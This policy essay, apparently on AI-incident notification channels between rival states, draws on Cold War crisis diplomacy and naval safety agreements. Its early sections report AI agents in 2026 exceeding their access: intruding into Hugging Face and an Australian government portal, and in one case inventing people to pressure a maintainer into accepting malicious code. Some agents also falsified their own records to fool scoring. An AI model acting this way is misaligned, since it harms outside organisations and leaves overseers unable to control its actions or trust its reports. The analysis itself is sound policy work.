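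Britain's evaluators had a similar problem at almost the same time. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test of seven models, which the institute ran 122 times with deliberate access to the live internet. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer, who refused to approve it.

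This behavior began on 25 July, and the institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. They stopped the runs within an hour. The institute told GitHub, which hosted the project, before publishing its report, and worked with the company to warn the users the agents had contacted. The institute has found no evidence of real harm.

Another long delay affected a foreign government. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, according to the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia*. The agent read non-public files and wrote files to an internal server, though officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September.

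Australia and the United States are close allies, and the agent apparently took nothing very sensitive, so the late warning caused no international crisis. China might react more strongly if it learned that an American agent had written files to one of its government servers three months earlier.

### How a test could look like an attack

If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company with servers in Shanghai, its security staff would have seen an intruder steal credentials, copy private code and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. The real Hugging Face had to separate genuine damage from decoy activity in more than 17,000 recorded events. For four days after publicly disclosing the intrusion, it did not know who was behind it. A Chinese investigator who found the name of an OpenAI computer in the records during those four days would have had good evidence of where the attack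 came from, but none that it was an accident.

The target would have increased the suspicion, because a rival's intelligence service might want private code and AI test data. The investigator might also know that OpenAI works with American government evaluators and wonder whether those evaluators had ordered the attack.

Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, soon said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). He could talk to OpenAI's staff and compare evidence. A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would probably have had to rely on the US and Chinese governments.

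The British incident would be even harder to explain to a rival, because a government body ran the agents. A British official could say that nobody had told the agents to attack anyone, but could not deny that the state was involved.

Even the records a government offered as proof might be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records they examined, because the agents wrongly expected the scoring software to check how they had reached their answers. An honest government could therefore pass on false evidence without knowing. If the other side found the alterations first, it would probably assume a human had made them.

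### What a first notice should contain

The match between OpenAI's evidence and Hugging Face's shows how little information it can take to connect two investigations. The companies made the connection with a few credentials, the name of a computer and an outside account that appeared in both sets of evidence. A first notice to a rival could rely on the same sort of details:

- the organization that ran the agents, and a statement of whether any official had ordered the intrusion
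- the time the activity began, and the internet addresses and accounts the agents used
- any stolen credentials that the victim should replace
- whether the agents are still active, and what the sender has shut down
- what the sender does not yet know, and when it will write again
- a technical contact who can answer questions at any hour

The sender can provide all of this without explaining how the agents escaped or how capable the model is, so a notice can be useful without leaking much. The receiver can act on the rest of the notice without believing the statement about orders. It can check the addresses against its own records and replace the credentials immediately, whether or not the intrusion was an accident.

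The sender should be careful when explaining motives. In its first public notice, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had gone to Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mostly wanted to understand the scoring. OpenAI had labeled its findings preliminary, and nobody seems to have held the change against it. But a rival could see a revised explanation as an exposed lie. India similarly gave Pakistan another reason for doubt when it changed its explanation from a technical fault to human error.

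A full investigation takes too long to wait for. METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents, but has also argued that narrower first investigations could give others the basic facts sooner, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Where to set the bar

A rule requiring notice only of serious harm would have missed most of the 2026 cases. The British institute found no harm, the Australian government knew of no access to personal data, and the companies that Anthropic warned had not noticed the intrusions. Harm is also a poor trigger for notice because it usually shows up on the victim's side, while the sender is the one who knows what caused it.

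A better trigger is evidence the sender can check for itself, such as signs that an agent has entered a system in the other country without permission. This trigger would have produced few notices. Anthropic's 141,006 runs produced three incidents, and the 19 actions in the British test came from only a few connected episodes, most of them the work of one agent. A rule that covered every internal alert, such as the scanning that OpenAI's staff saw on 27 June, would have produced far more notices, most of them useless to a foreign government.

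These figures come mostly from tests, which are a small part of AI agent use. The agent on the Medicare portal was doing research, and agents doing such work for many customers could cause many more minor intrusions. Governments could have technical staff regularly exchange lists of these and save urgent notices for agents that are still active or have reached something like a hospital or a power grid. The sender might have to issue an urgent notice before confirming the intrusion, and should then state that it is unconfirmed.

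The United States and China could test any proposed rule on incidents that are already public. For example, they could go through the Hugging Face case day by day and ask when a notice would have gone out, who would have received it and what the sender could truthfully have reported. Specialists who spoke to VOA before the November talks thought even exchanging information about recent incidents would be a worthwhile start.

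### Can a warning be worse than silence?

The best argument against sending notices is that they can reveal intrusions the victim would never have found. This was true of two of the organizations Anthropic warned. If the victim were a rival's defense ministry, an honest notice might start a crisis that would not have happened if no notice had been sent.

Whether silence is safer depends on how likely the victim is to find out anyway. Suppose notifying the victim of an accidental intrusion leads to a dangerous confrontation once in 100 cases, while the victim's discovery of a concealed intrusion leads to one once in ten. Silence is then safer only if victims would discover fewer than 10% of concealed intrusions. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion within days, so a government that counted on going unnoticed would be taking a large risk. Silence also leaves the victim's stolen credentials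 in use, and criminals could find them.

A second argument is that once a channel exists, silence itself becomes suspicious. Suppose a government has traced 200 intrusions to AI agents from a rival country, and half of them were attacks. With no channel, each has a 50% chance of being an attack. Now suppose the rival sends honest notices about 80 of the 100 accidents and says nothing about its attacks. Of the 120 intrusions without a notice, 100 are attacks, or 83%. The channel has cleared up 80 accidents, but the other 20 look much more like attacks than before. (A rival that sent false notices about its attacks would change these numbers.)

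This effect depends on how quickly the sender learns about its own accidents. If it has discovered only ten of the 100 by the end of the first day, an intrusion without a notice has a 53% chance of being an attack, hardly more than before. The delays of 2026 suggest this is the more realistic figure. A government that treats a day of silence as proof of an attack will therefore often be wrong.

The historical cases favor sending the warning. Norway's message did not cause the alarm in 1995, and silence made things worse in 2022. Neither case involved a warning about an intrusion that the other side had missed, so they don't rebut the first argument. But a government that stays silent has to hope that the victim won't find the intrusion, or will react calmly if it does.

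Answers to questions sent through the channel need as much care as notices. If China had asked on 17 July whether American agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have had no evidence of it, so American officials could honestly have said no. Three days later they would have had to retract that answer. Saying "We have found no sign of it so far" would have been just as honest and much easier to correct.

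## Deception through crisis channels

A government can use an incident channel to lie as well as to warn. In 1962 the Soviet Union used private contacts with President Kennedy's brother to hide the nuclear missiles it was sending to Cuba. Weeks later, the two governments needed such contacts to avoid a war over the missiles.

### The Soviet assurances

Georgi Bolshakov was a press attaché at the Soviet embassy in Washington and an officer in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence. He met Attorney General Robert Kennedy more than 40 times in 15 months, according to *Diplomatic Back Channels Were Once Seen as a Good Thing* (Usdin, 2018). Unofficial or secret lines of communication like this one are called back channels. The Kennedys ignored FBI warnings about Bolshakov because they hoped that talking openly with him would improve relations with Nikita Khrushchev. In August 1962, President Kennedy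 told him that American aircraft would stop inspecting Soviet ships on their way to Cuba. Bolshakov flew home, briefed Khrushchev and returned with a message for the president.

In Robert Kennedy's memoir *Thirteen Days* (1969), an unnamed embassy official, evidently Bolshakov, brings a message from Khrushchev that no surface-to-surface missiles would be sent to Cuba under any circumstances. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had given Kennedy much the same assurance, which he said came from Khrushchev, on 4 September, when the missiles were already on their way.

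On 16 October 1962, the CIA showed President Kennedy photographs of a missile site in Cuba. Two days later he met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who said on instructions from Moscow that Soviet aid to Cuba was purely defensive. Kennedy had not yet decided what to do, so he did not mention the photographs. According to the American record, the JFK Library's *Memorandum of Conversation with Andrei Gromyko* (1962), he told Gromyko that the United States presumed the weapons were defensive. Each man therefore misled the other, and Gromyko reported the next day that the situation was "completely satisfactory".

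### What each messenger knew

Gromyko knew about the missiles, as the historian Raymond Garthoff noted in the same bulletin as Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents*. Dobrynin apparently did not. Robert Kennedy visited him late on 23 October, the day after the president revealed the missiles on television, and asked whether the Soviet government had told him about them. Dobrynin replied with a question, then said that his information was a matter for his government. His secret report, *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to the USSR MFA* (1962), records that Kennedy concluded Dobrynin had not known. Kennedy's conclusion seems right, although an ambassador who did know might have given the same answers. Dobrynin had also asked in early September how he should answer a private question from Kennedy, according to The New York Review of Books.

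It is less clear whether Bolshakov knew about the missiles. Usdin describes him as playing a part that Moscow had written, which he could have done either way.

A messenger who believes a lie is more convincing than one who knows the truth, because he can answer questions sincerely. People who trust him will tend to trust the message. The Kennedys could judge whether Bolshakov seemed honest, but they could not learn from this whether Khrushchev had been honest with him.

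It is hard to measure how much the Soviet assurances helped the deception. According to Dobrynin's report, Robert Kennedy said that his brother had believed all of them and staked his political future on them. Robert Kennedy's memoir, *Thirteen Days*, instead says that he doubted Dobrynin from the start and that the president issued a public warning the same afternoon. Robert Kennedy had reason to exaggerate the trust when he was accusing Dobrynin of betraying it, and to play it down later. The assurances also matched what American intelligence expected. Its four official reports on Cuba and the Caribbean in 1962 all advised that the Soviet Union would not put offensive weapons there.

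The Soviet Union lost a useful channel because of the lie. Dobrynin asked why the president had not contacted Khrushchev privately before announcing a naval blockade. Robert Kennedy answered that there would have been no point when even the Soviet foreign minister was repeating the false story. The president made the same complaint to Khrushchev in his *Letter From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev, October 25, 1962*, which mentions "the most explicit assurances", both public and private.

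The Kennedys stopped using Bolshakov. On 5 November a Washington Post column described how Moscow had used him, but did not name him. In *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA Dobrynin to USSR Foreign Ministry* (1962), Dobrynin reported that he thought the details could only have come from Robert Kennedy. Kennedy dealt with Dobrynin instead of Bolshakov, although Dobrynin had passed on the same lie, probably in part because he believed Moscow had deceived Dobrynin too.

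### An offer that nobody had authorized

On 26 October, Aleksandr Feklisov, the KGB's chief in Washington, had lunch with John Scali, a reporter for ABC News. Scali told the State Department that Feklisov had suggested a deal in which the Soviet Union would dismantle the bases under UN supervision, Fidel Castro would promise never to accept offensive weapons, and the United States would promise not to invade Cuba. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, considered this the first concrete Soviet offer.

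A vaguer letter from Khrushchev arrived later that afternoon. By itself, it promised only that future Soviet ships would carry no weapons, but American officials read it together with Scali's report and thought they had an acceptable proposal. Scali met Feklisov again that evening and said that the "highest authority" saw real possibilities in the proposal. Feklisov kept asking whether Scali spoke for the White House.

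Fursenko and Naftali found in KGB files that Moscow had not made the offer, although President Kennedy was convinced that Feklisov spoke for Khrushchev. Feklisov reported that Scali had suggested the deal, but the historians could not establish which man proposed it. Feklisov's report reached Moscow about 17 hours after the lunch and then spent four hours in the KGB chairman's office. By the time the Foreign Ministry received it, Khrushchev had already sent his next letter.

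This mistake did little harm, because Khrushchev was considering something similar. Another unofficial message may have been more damaging. On 23 October two American journalists, apparently on a hint from Robert Kennedy, told Bolshakov that the United States might trade its Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. The American Interest's *The Dangers of Back Channels* (2017) argues that the president had not authorized this, and that the hint, along with a column by Walter Lippmann, probably encouraged Khrushchev to demand such a trade publicly on 27 October, the most dangerous day of the crisis. The hint's influence is uncertain, since a Soviet leader later told the Cubans that the idea had come from Lippmann's column.

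### The private talks that helped

That evening Robert Kennedy asked Dobrynin to his office. He warned that the United States would bomb the missile bases if necessary, and offered a promise not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union made the missiles unusable. When Dobrynin asked about Turkey, Kennedy said that the president could withdraw the Jupiter missiles there in four or five months but could not say so publicly. Robert Kennedy wanted an answer the next day, according to Dobrynin's report, *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962).

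Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to remove the missiles. The American Interest points out that he had already told his colleagues he would give in before Dobrynin's report arrived. The report, especially its warning of war, made him hurry. The meeting therefore helped end the crisis, though it probably did not decide the outcome.

Even this channel was not completely honest. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that only two or three other people in Washington knew about the offer on Turkey, but McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, later counted nine. American officials denied for years that they had made a deal. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, who had edited *Thirteen Days* after Kennedy's death, admitted cutting a clear reference to the deal from the book, according to documents collected by the National Security Archive, a research institute. The talks worked partly because both governments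 were willing to mislead others, including America's allies.

When Dobrynin later brought a letter putting the understanding in writing, Kennedy gave it back because he feared it could ruin his career if it came out. He also said the missiles had brought suspicion "even into confidential channels". The Soviet government had to take the promise on trust, and the United States removed the Jupiters in 1963.

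### The hotline and the 1973 alert

The slow messages of 1962 were one reason the two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, the hotline. It carried encrypted text, which gave each side time to translate and think. A faster line would have helped with Feklisov's report, but it would not have solved the problem of false or ambiguous assurances.

In October 1973, during the war between Israel and an alliance led by Egypt and Syria, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, first used the hotline to protest against Israeli violations of a ceasefire. On the night of 24 October he sent President Nixon a more serious letter, probably through Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, proposing that the two countries act together in the Middle East. In the letter, published as *Message From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Nixon*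 (1973), he added that if the Americans would not act promptly, the Soviet Union would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally".

The official copy arrived at 10 p.m. By about 11:30 p.m., American officials had decided to raise the alert level of forces around the world to DEFCON 3. Nixon was asleep, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept*. In his memoirs, quoted by the Nixon Foundation (2014), he says he called for a firm response to a "scarcely veiled threat".

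In the Christian Science Monitor, a former Soviet official who attended the leadership's meeting the next day recalls that Brezhnev could not understand why the Americans felt threatened, because he thought his letter was mainly about joint action. The Soviet military had not planned to intervene. Some at the meeting wanted to mobilize troops in response to the alert, until Brezhnev suggested ignoring it.

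This account dates from 20 years later and makes Brezhnev look peaceful, but it isn't simply flattering, because it also describes his defense minister's proposal to call up at least 50,000 men. American fears also had some basis. *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, a history from the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, notes that the Soviet Union had put seven airborne divisions on alert earlier in the war.

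Historians generally agree that Brezhnev's letter helped cause the alert. The National Security Archive says the letter prompted it, while Naftali puts more weight on intelligence that a Soviet ship might be carrying nuclear weapons to Egypt, according to the news agency JTA. The two explanations are compatible, since an official worried about the ship would have read the letter with more alarm. An article summarized in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* attributes the episode to poor Soviet crisis management rather than to a plan to weaken American influence.

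If the Soviet Union never planned to intervene, the alert prevented nothing. But the Americans could easily have believed that it had stopped an intervention, because no Soviet troops arrived.

### Why rivals ever believe each other

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that take no money or effort to send and that nobody can enforce. Cheap talk can still be informative if the sender has no reason to lie. Two drivers approaching a narrow bridge can believe each other's hand signals because neither wants a crash. Likewise, a government whose AI agent has strayed into a foreign hospital wants the other side to know it was an accident. But a government behind a deliberate attack may want the other side to believe the same thing, so the other side can't tell from the words alone whether the claim is true.

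Reputation is one reason to tell the truth anyway. The political scientist Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that governments are usually honest in disputes because a state caught bluffing finds it harder to make others believe it next time. Suppose a lie would gain a government 10 points, but there is a 60% chance that its rival will find out and stop trusting it, a loss of 20 points. The average loss is 12 points, so the lie isn't worth telling, though it would be if the gain were 15 points.

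A government's concern for its reputation is more likely to keep it honest in routine messages than in messages about something it badly wants. Khrushchev could hardly have expected to hide missile bases in Cuba forever, so he must have thought the missiles were worth the damage to his reputation, or given that damage little thought.

A costly signal is more convincing because a dishonest sender would be reluctant to send it. Robert Kennedy's warning on 27 October was easier to believe because the United States was visibly preparing for war. After an AI intrusion, the government responsible could give the victim the internet addresses and stolen passwords its agent used. It would lose little by doing so if the intrusion was an accident, but an attacker would lose access it had worked to get. An attacker with a second way into the network could still hand over the first and keep its access.

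### What "this was an accident" is worth

Suppose 19% of alarms mean an attack, as in the earlier example of a warning system, and the rest come from accidents involving the rival's AI agents. Of 100 alarms, 19 are attacks and 81 are accidents. If the rival sends a notice after 90% of the accidents, it sends about 73 honest notices. If it also claims an accident after 30% of its attacks, it sends about 6 false ones. A notice then lowers the chance that an alarm means an attack from 19% to about 7%.

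The value of the notice depends on how often attackers send one too:

| Share of attacks followed by a false notice | Chance of attack after a notice | Chance of attack if no notice arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 30% | 7% | 62% |
| 60% | 14% | 48% |
| 90% | 19% | 19% |

In the last row, attackers claim an accident as often as honest senders do, so the receiver learns nothing from the notice. The channel still works in the other rows, even though some notices are lies.

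The assumption that honest governments report 90% of accidents is generous, because companies in 2026 were slow to discover what their agents had done. An attacker knows about its own attack from the start and can have a notice ready. If honest senders can report only 10% of accidents on the first day, while attackers send notices after 30% of attacks, a notice that day raises the chance that the incident was an attack from 19% to 41%. A very quick and confident explanation may therefore deserve more suspicion than a late one, unless the sender can show how it found out so fast.

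### How a government could misuse an AI notice

No government is publicly known to have lied to another through an AI incident channel. The following cases are hypothetical.

In the first scenario, an intelligence service sends an AI agent to explore a rival's power grid. When the rival notices, the service's government sends a notice blaming a company's runaway test. The real accidents of 2026 would make this story more believable. The officials who send the notice might believe it themselves, as Dobrynin apparently believed his assurances in 1962. Staff from an AI safety institute would be especially convincing, because foreign testers may already know and trust them. If the lie came out, it could damage joint testing as well as the channel.

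A government could also invent an incident to slow its rival down. It might claim that a common training method had produced a model that secretly disabled its own safeguards, and urge the other side to stop using the method for three months. In a close race, the sender would benefit from the delay whether or not the warning was true, so the rival could learn very little from the warning alone. The rival could ask the sender to pause too, and watch for a drop in electricity use at the sender's data centers. But a sender that was waiting for new chips anyway would lose little by pausing, and a rival that dismissed a true warning could repeat the accident.

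A notice can also deceive by leaving something out. For example, a government might admit that its AI agent entered a foreign network but describe it as an ordinary model using a known flaw, when the agent had discovered a new one. Soviet officials in 1962 likewise talked about the defensive weapons in Cuba, which were real, while hiding the missiles. A government may have a legitimate reason to keep a software flaw secret, but it would be safer to say that it is withholding technical details than to deny that there are any, because a denial could be exposed as false.

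In the last case, a criminal group or a third country forges a notice. The forger might claim that an AI agent has entered the receiver's missile-warning computers and ask the operators to disconnect them. If the operators obeyed, they would weaken their own country's missile warning, as the forger intended.

### Checking the sender and the story

The usual defense against forgery is a digital signature. The two governments first exchange public keys, preferably in person. The sender's computer uses a matching secret key to produce a signature for each notice, and the receiver checks the signature with the public key. The check fails if anyone has changed even one word. Each notice also includes the time and a serial number, so the receiver can detect an old notice that a forger has sent again.

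A valid signature proves only that somebody used the right key. Someone could steal the key, or an official with access could send a message his government had not approved. Before acting on a request as drastic as disconnecting missile-warning computers, the receiver should call back on a separate line to confirm it. The governments could also agree that only signed notices count as official, which would have avoided the confusion over Feklisov and Scali.

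But authentication would not have exposed the lie in the Soviet assurances about Cuba in 1962 or the misunderstanding over Brezhnev's letter in 1973, because all of those messages really came from the Soviet government.

Attaching evidence to a notice helps the receiver detect lies. Suppose honest senders and attackers both claim an accident 90% of the time, so the claim alone doesn't help the receiver distinguish them. If the records pass the receiver's checks in 80% of honest cases and only 20% of dishonest ones, a notice that passes lowers the chance of an attack from 19% to about 6%, and one that fails raises it to 48%. Slightly more than half of the notices that fail would still be honest, so a failed check is a reason to ask questions rather than retaliate. This matters for AI because agents sometimes alter their own records, as they did in the Hugging Face case.

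Records that only the sender holds are the easiest to fake, and a rival could learn from full logs how the agent worked. The receiver can rely more on evidence it gathers itself. Robert Kennedy wrote that he told Dobrynin on 27 October 1962 that without flights over Cuba, the Americans would still have believed what Khrushchev said about missiles there. The victim of an AI intrusion has its own server records, but the sender will usually hold the evidence of whether anybody ordered the intrusion, and the victim can't inspect it.

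## Whether military confidence-building measures reduced dangerous incidents

Dangerous encounters between the US and Soviet navies became rarer after the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 (INCSEA), though it is harder to show that the agreement was the reason. INCSEA, probably the most admired confidence-building measure of the Cold War, relied on both navies having photographs, charts and a damaged ship to examine when they blamed each other for a collision. Later measures in Europe and between the United States and China have a more mixed record.

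### The rules at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet crews aimed weapons at each other, flew low over each other's ships and steered into each other's path. Admiral Elmo Zumwalt, who later led the US Navy, called this a "running game of chicken" and admitted that both sides played it. On 10 May 1967 a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS Walker in the Sea of Japan, and another hit the same ship the next day. Gerald Ford, then the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, wanted the government to consider letting the Navy open fire in such cases, as the historian David Winkler recounts in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996). In April 1968 President Johnson's administration instead proposed talks, which the Soviet Union accepted two and a half years later.

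*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) sets out the rules. Ships had to stay well clear of each other and avoid hindering a carrier that was launching aircraft. They could not simulate attacks, launch objects towards a passing ship or light up its bridge. Pilots could not simulate attacks or perform aerobatics over ships. Each side also had to warn sailors and pilots before doing anything dangerous on the high seas. During the first year, the two navies added signals that captains could use to show their intentions, and in 1973 a protocol banned simulated attacks on civilian ships.

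The navies also met every year to review their complaints. A navy with a complaint sent the details to the other side's naval attaché well before the meeting, giving the other side time to investigate. The talks were private and held between naval officers rather than diplomats. Chai, a Taiwanese naval officer, thinks both of these arrangements helped, and adds that videotapes and navigation logs could usually show who was at fault (*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*, 2003). According to a U.S. Naval Institute article on safety at sea, a Soviet admiral admitted at one meeting that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished.

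Personal relations mattered too. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) recounts how the Soviet delegation's luggage went missing on the way to the first review in 1973. The American admiral, for reasons he never understood, told his Soviet counterpart that the Americans had not finished searching it. The Soviet admiral praised his honesty for the rest of the visit.

The annual review meetings continued when relations were bad. In April 1980, a few months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the US Navy complained of eight incidents in about two weeks around the USS Harlan County, a ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the Navy considered postponing that year's review. A Pentagon lawyer objected that the review was the proper place to seek redress, and that the Soviets might treat a delay as a breach of the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow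 in May but declined the more lavish entertainment. According to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022), the Soviet officers kept pointing out that their navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

### Did the agreement cause the fall?

The usual evidence for INCSEA is a fall from more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s to about 40. Chai takes the second number from John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, who reported about 40 potentially dangerous incidents between June 1982 and June 1983. Pedrozo, a retired Navy lawyer, writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year two years after the agreement took effect. Both could be right, but it seems more likely that they cite the same figures with different dates. Chai's date is easier to trace.

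The two numbers may not measure the same thing, since a "potentially dangerous" incident need not be a "serious" one. Both are also American counts, and a Soviet count might differ because Moscow complained particularly about American jets flying low over its ships.

Judging the fall in incidents also requires knowing how often the ships met. Suppose they met 1,000 times a year in the late 1960s, so that 10% of meetings led to a serious incident. If they still met 1,000 times in 1983, 40 incidents would mean the risk had fallen to 4%. If they met only 500 times, it would have fallen only to 8%. But the real number of meetings probably didn't fall. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, describes several quiet years after 1972, followed by changes in American strategy that brought the two fleets into more contact.

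Détente, the improvement in relations during the early 1970s, could explain an early fall in incidents, but not easily a low number in 1982 and 1983, when relations were terrible. The growing experience of Soviet captains is a more plausible rival explanation. During the negotiations, a Soviet captain told an American delegate that his navy had grown so fast that it had put men in their early thirties in command of new missile ships, and worried about their maturity and seamanship. Ten years later, the Soviet Navy would have had more experienced captains with or without an agreement.

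The best evidence for INCSEA comes from specific complaints that led to changes in behavior. In 1983 Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped." The Americans also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Lehman had little reason to praise the Soviet Navy, since he was building up the US fleet to compete with it.

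A harder case came later that year, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007. Soviet ships harassed the Americans and Japanese trying to recover the wreckage. The US Navy protested through the agreement's procedure, and the commander of the Pacific Fleet recalled that the Soviets stopped. This account comes from American officers who valued the agreement, but détente and better seamanship don't explain the change it describes.

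A stronger test would compare navies that had such an agreement with navies that did not. Twelve NATO countries eventually signed one with Moscow, according to the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union*, but at different times. Britain did not sign until 1986. If dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships fell after the 1972 agreement while British ships had as many as before, the agreement would explain much of the decline. Totals for the American and Soviet navies alone can't show whether it did.

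Zhang, a Chinese historian who studied American records of the negotiations, is more skeptical. *Beyond Competition* argues that both governments mainly wanted to reduce incidents in ways that suited their other aims, and that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". This is probably true, but the criticism is milder than it sounds, because the crews of rival fleets are less likely to start a war by accident if they follow each other at a safe distance.

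### What the navies left out

INCSEA looks more successful partly because its negotiators avoided some of the hardest problems. The agreement did not cover submerged submarines, which both countries wanted to keep hidden. In 1974 a Soviet attack submarine struck the American missile submarine James Madison off Scotland while both were underwater. Ten years later another Soviet submarine hit the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk, as The National Interest's *In 1984, a Russian Nuclear Attack Submarine* describes.

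The agreement also applied only to the high seas, not to a country's own waters. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea to assert a right of passage that Moscow denied, and two Soviet warships deliberately rammed them. The captains understood one another, but their governments disagreed about the law. The collisions led the two governments to negotiate a common interpretation the following year.

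The rules also did not set a minimum distance between ships or aircraft, although the Soviets had wanted one. The question of fixed distances came up again after Russia's intervention in Ukraine. In February 2017 a Russian attack aircraft passed within 200 yards of the USS Porter at more than 500 knots, and that November a Russian fighter came within 50 feet of an American patrol plane. An article about revising INCSEA, also from the U.S. Naval Institute, suggests that fixed distances might now help, since radar and GPS make them easy to measure. The two navies were still holding reviews under INCSEA in 2021, when they met in Moscow, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). The meetings continued even though much of the good conduct they were supposed to protect had ended.

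### Announcing exercises in Europe

On land, European governments worried more about an army using an exercise to hide preparations for an attack than about collisions. Under the Stockholm Document of 1986, 35 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, had to give 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and invite foreign observers to those with at least 17,000 troops. A country with doubts could demand an inspection, and each host had to accept up to three a year. Four inspectors could spend 48 hours looking at the area from the ground and the air, though the host could keep them out of sensitive sites. American officers carried out the first of these inspections near Minsk in August 1987.

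The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of information about each country's forces, visits to check it, and a 48-hour deadline for answering questions about unusual troop movements. It also asked governments to name a contact for dangerous military accidents and to tell other countries about them quickly. The United States and China now want a similar arrangement for AI.

It is hard to tell how much these measures achieved in their early years, because the Cold War was ending and Soviet troops soon went home. Fear of a surprise attack would have faded anyway.

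Russia later found ways around the rules. It held surprise exercises, which the Vienna Document exempts from advance notice. For its Zapad exercise in 2017, it declared 12,700 troops, below the threshold for inviting observers, which by then was 13,000. Western governments believed the real number was much higher. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document to ask Russia to explain the forces gathering near Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer by the deadline, and it invaded on 24 February. In 2023, it stopped supplying the annual information about its forces.

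No notification rule could have stopped a government that had decided to invade. Ukraine's question still had some value, because a government with an innocent explanation would have had good reason to give it.

### The United States and China

The United States and China signed their Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It provided for yearly private meetings, as INCSEA did, but included no signals for ships. American negotiators kept the phrase "incidents at sea" out of the title because it sounded like the Cold War. Navies around the Pacific, including China's, later agreed to use a common set of signals. In November 2014 the American and Chinese defense ministers approved rules of behavior for encounters between ships, including a ban on simulated attacks. Ten months later the two countries added rules for aircraft.

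The first serious test came on 1 April 2001, before any of these rules existed, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles from Hainan, an island in southern China. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for eleven days. American officials had trouble getting anyone in Beijing to take their calls, and the US ambassador waited about twelve hours for his first meeting. The two militaries held a special meeting under the 1998 agreement that September, months after the crisis had ended.

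Something similar happened in February 2023. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to China's defense minister. China refused, and later said the shooting had created the wrong atmosphere for a call. In both cases, phone lines were available but Chinese officials were unwilling to use them. They may have been waiting for their leaders to decide what to say, and refusing to talk was also a way to show anger.

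China also suspended the regular meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. Disputes disrupted the Soviet meetings less. Caspar Weinberger, the US defense secretary, delayed one by six months in 1985 after a Soviet guard killed an American officer in East Germany, but it still took place that year. One reason for the difference may have been legal status, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's article on safety at sea. INCSEA was an agreement between governments, while the Chinese measures are between defense ministries, and China's leaders can more easily order a ministry to break off contact.

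Pentagon figures show that the rules the United States and China adopted for encounters between their aircraft have not prevented risky flying. In October 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the ten years before that. The rise came several years after the two countries adopted the rules. The count depends on what Americans considered risky, and it doesn't show how many intercepts were safe.

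Admiral Samuel Paparo, then the nominee to lead American forces in the region, thought Chinese crews had been "directed to be more aggressive". If he was right, a better description of safe flying would have made little difference, because the pilots already knew how to fly safely. American officials said risky intercepts became less common after Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2023. The maritime meetings had not yet resumed, so a decision by China's leaders is a more likely cause than talks between naval officers.

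The meetings have at least been regular since then. In November 2025 the two sides discussed "typical cases" of encounters between their forces, according to The Straits Times' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says*. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that they met again from 18 to 20 November 2026, while Trump and Xi were meeting in Shenzhen, and reviewed how well their forces had followed the rules. A separate working group on crisis communication had met in Washington earlier that month.

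### Does safer surveillance mean more surveillance?

Chinese officials object that safety rules treat the American presence near China's coast as normal. After the talks in May 2026, the Chinese military again condemned "close-in reconnaissance", according to Anadolu's *Chinese, US militaries hold talks to ‘avoid miscalculation’* (2026). The United States considers these flights lawful and wants to make them safe, but China wants fewer of them, and the danger of a collision is one of the few things that might discourage the flights.

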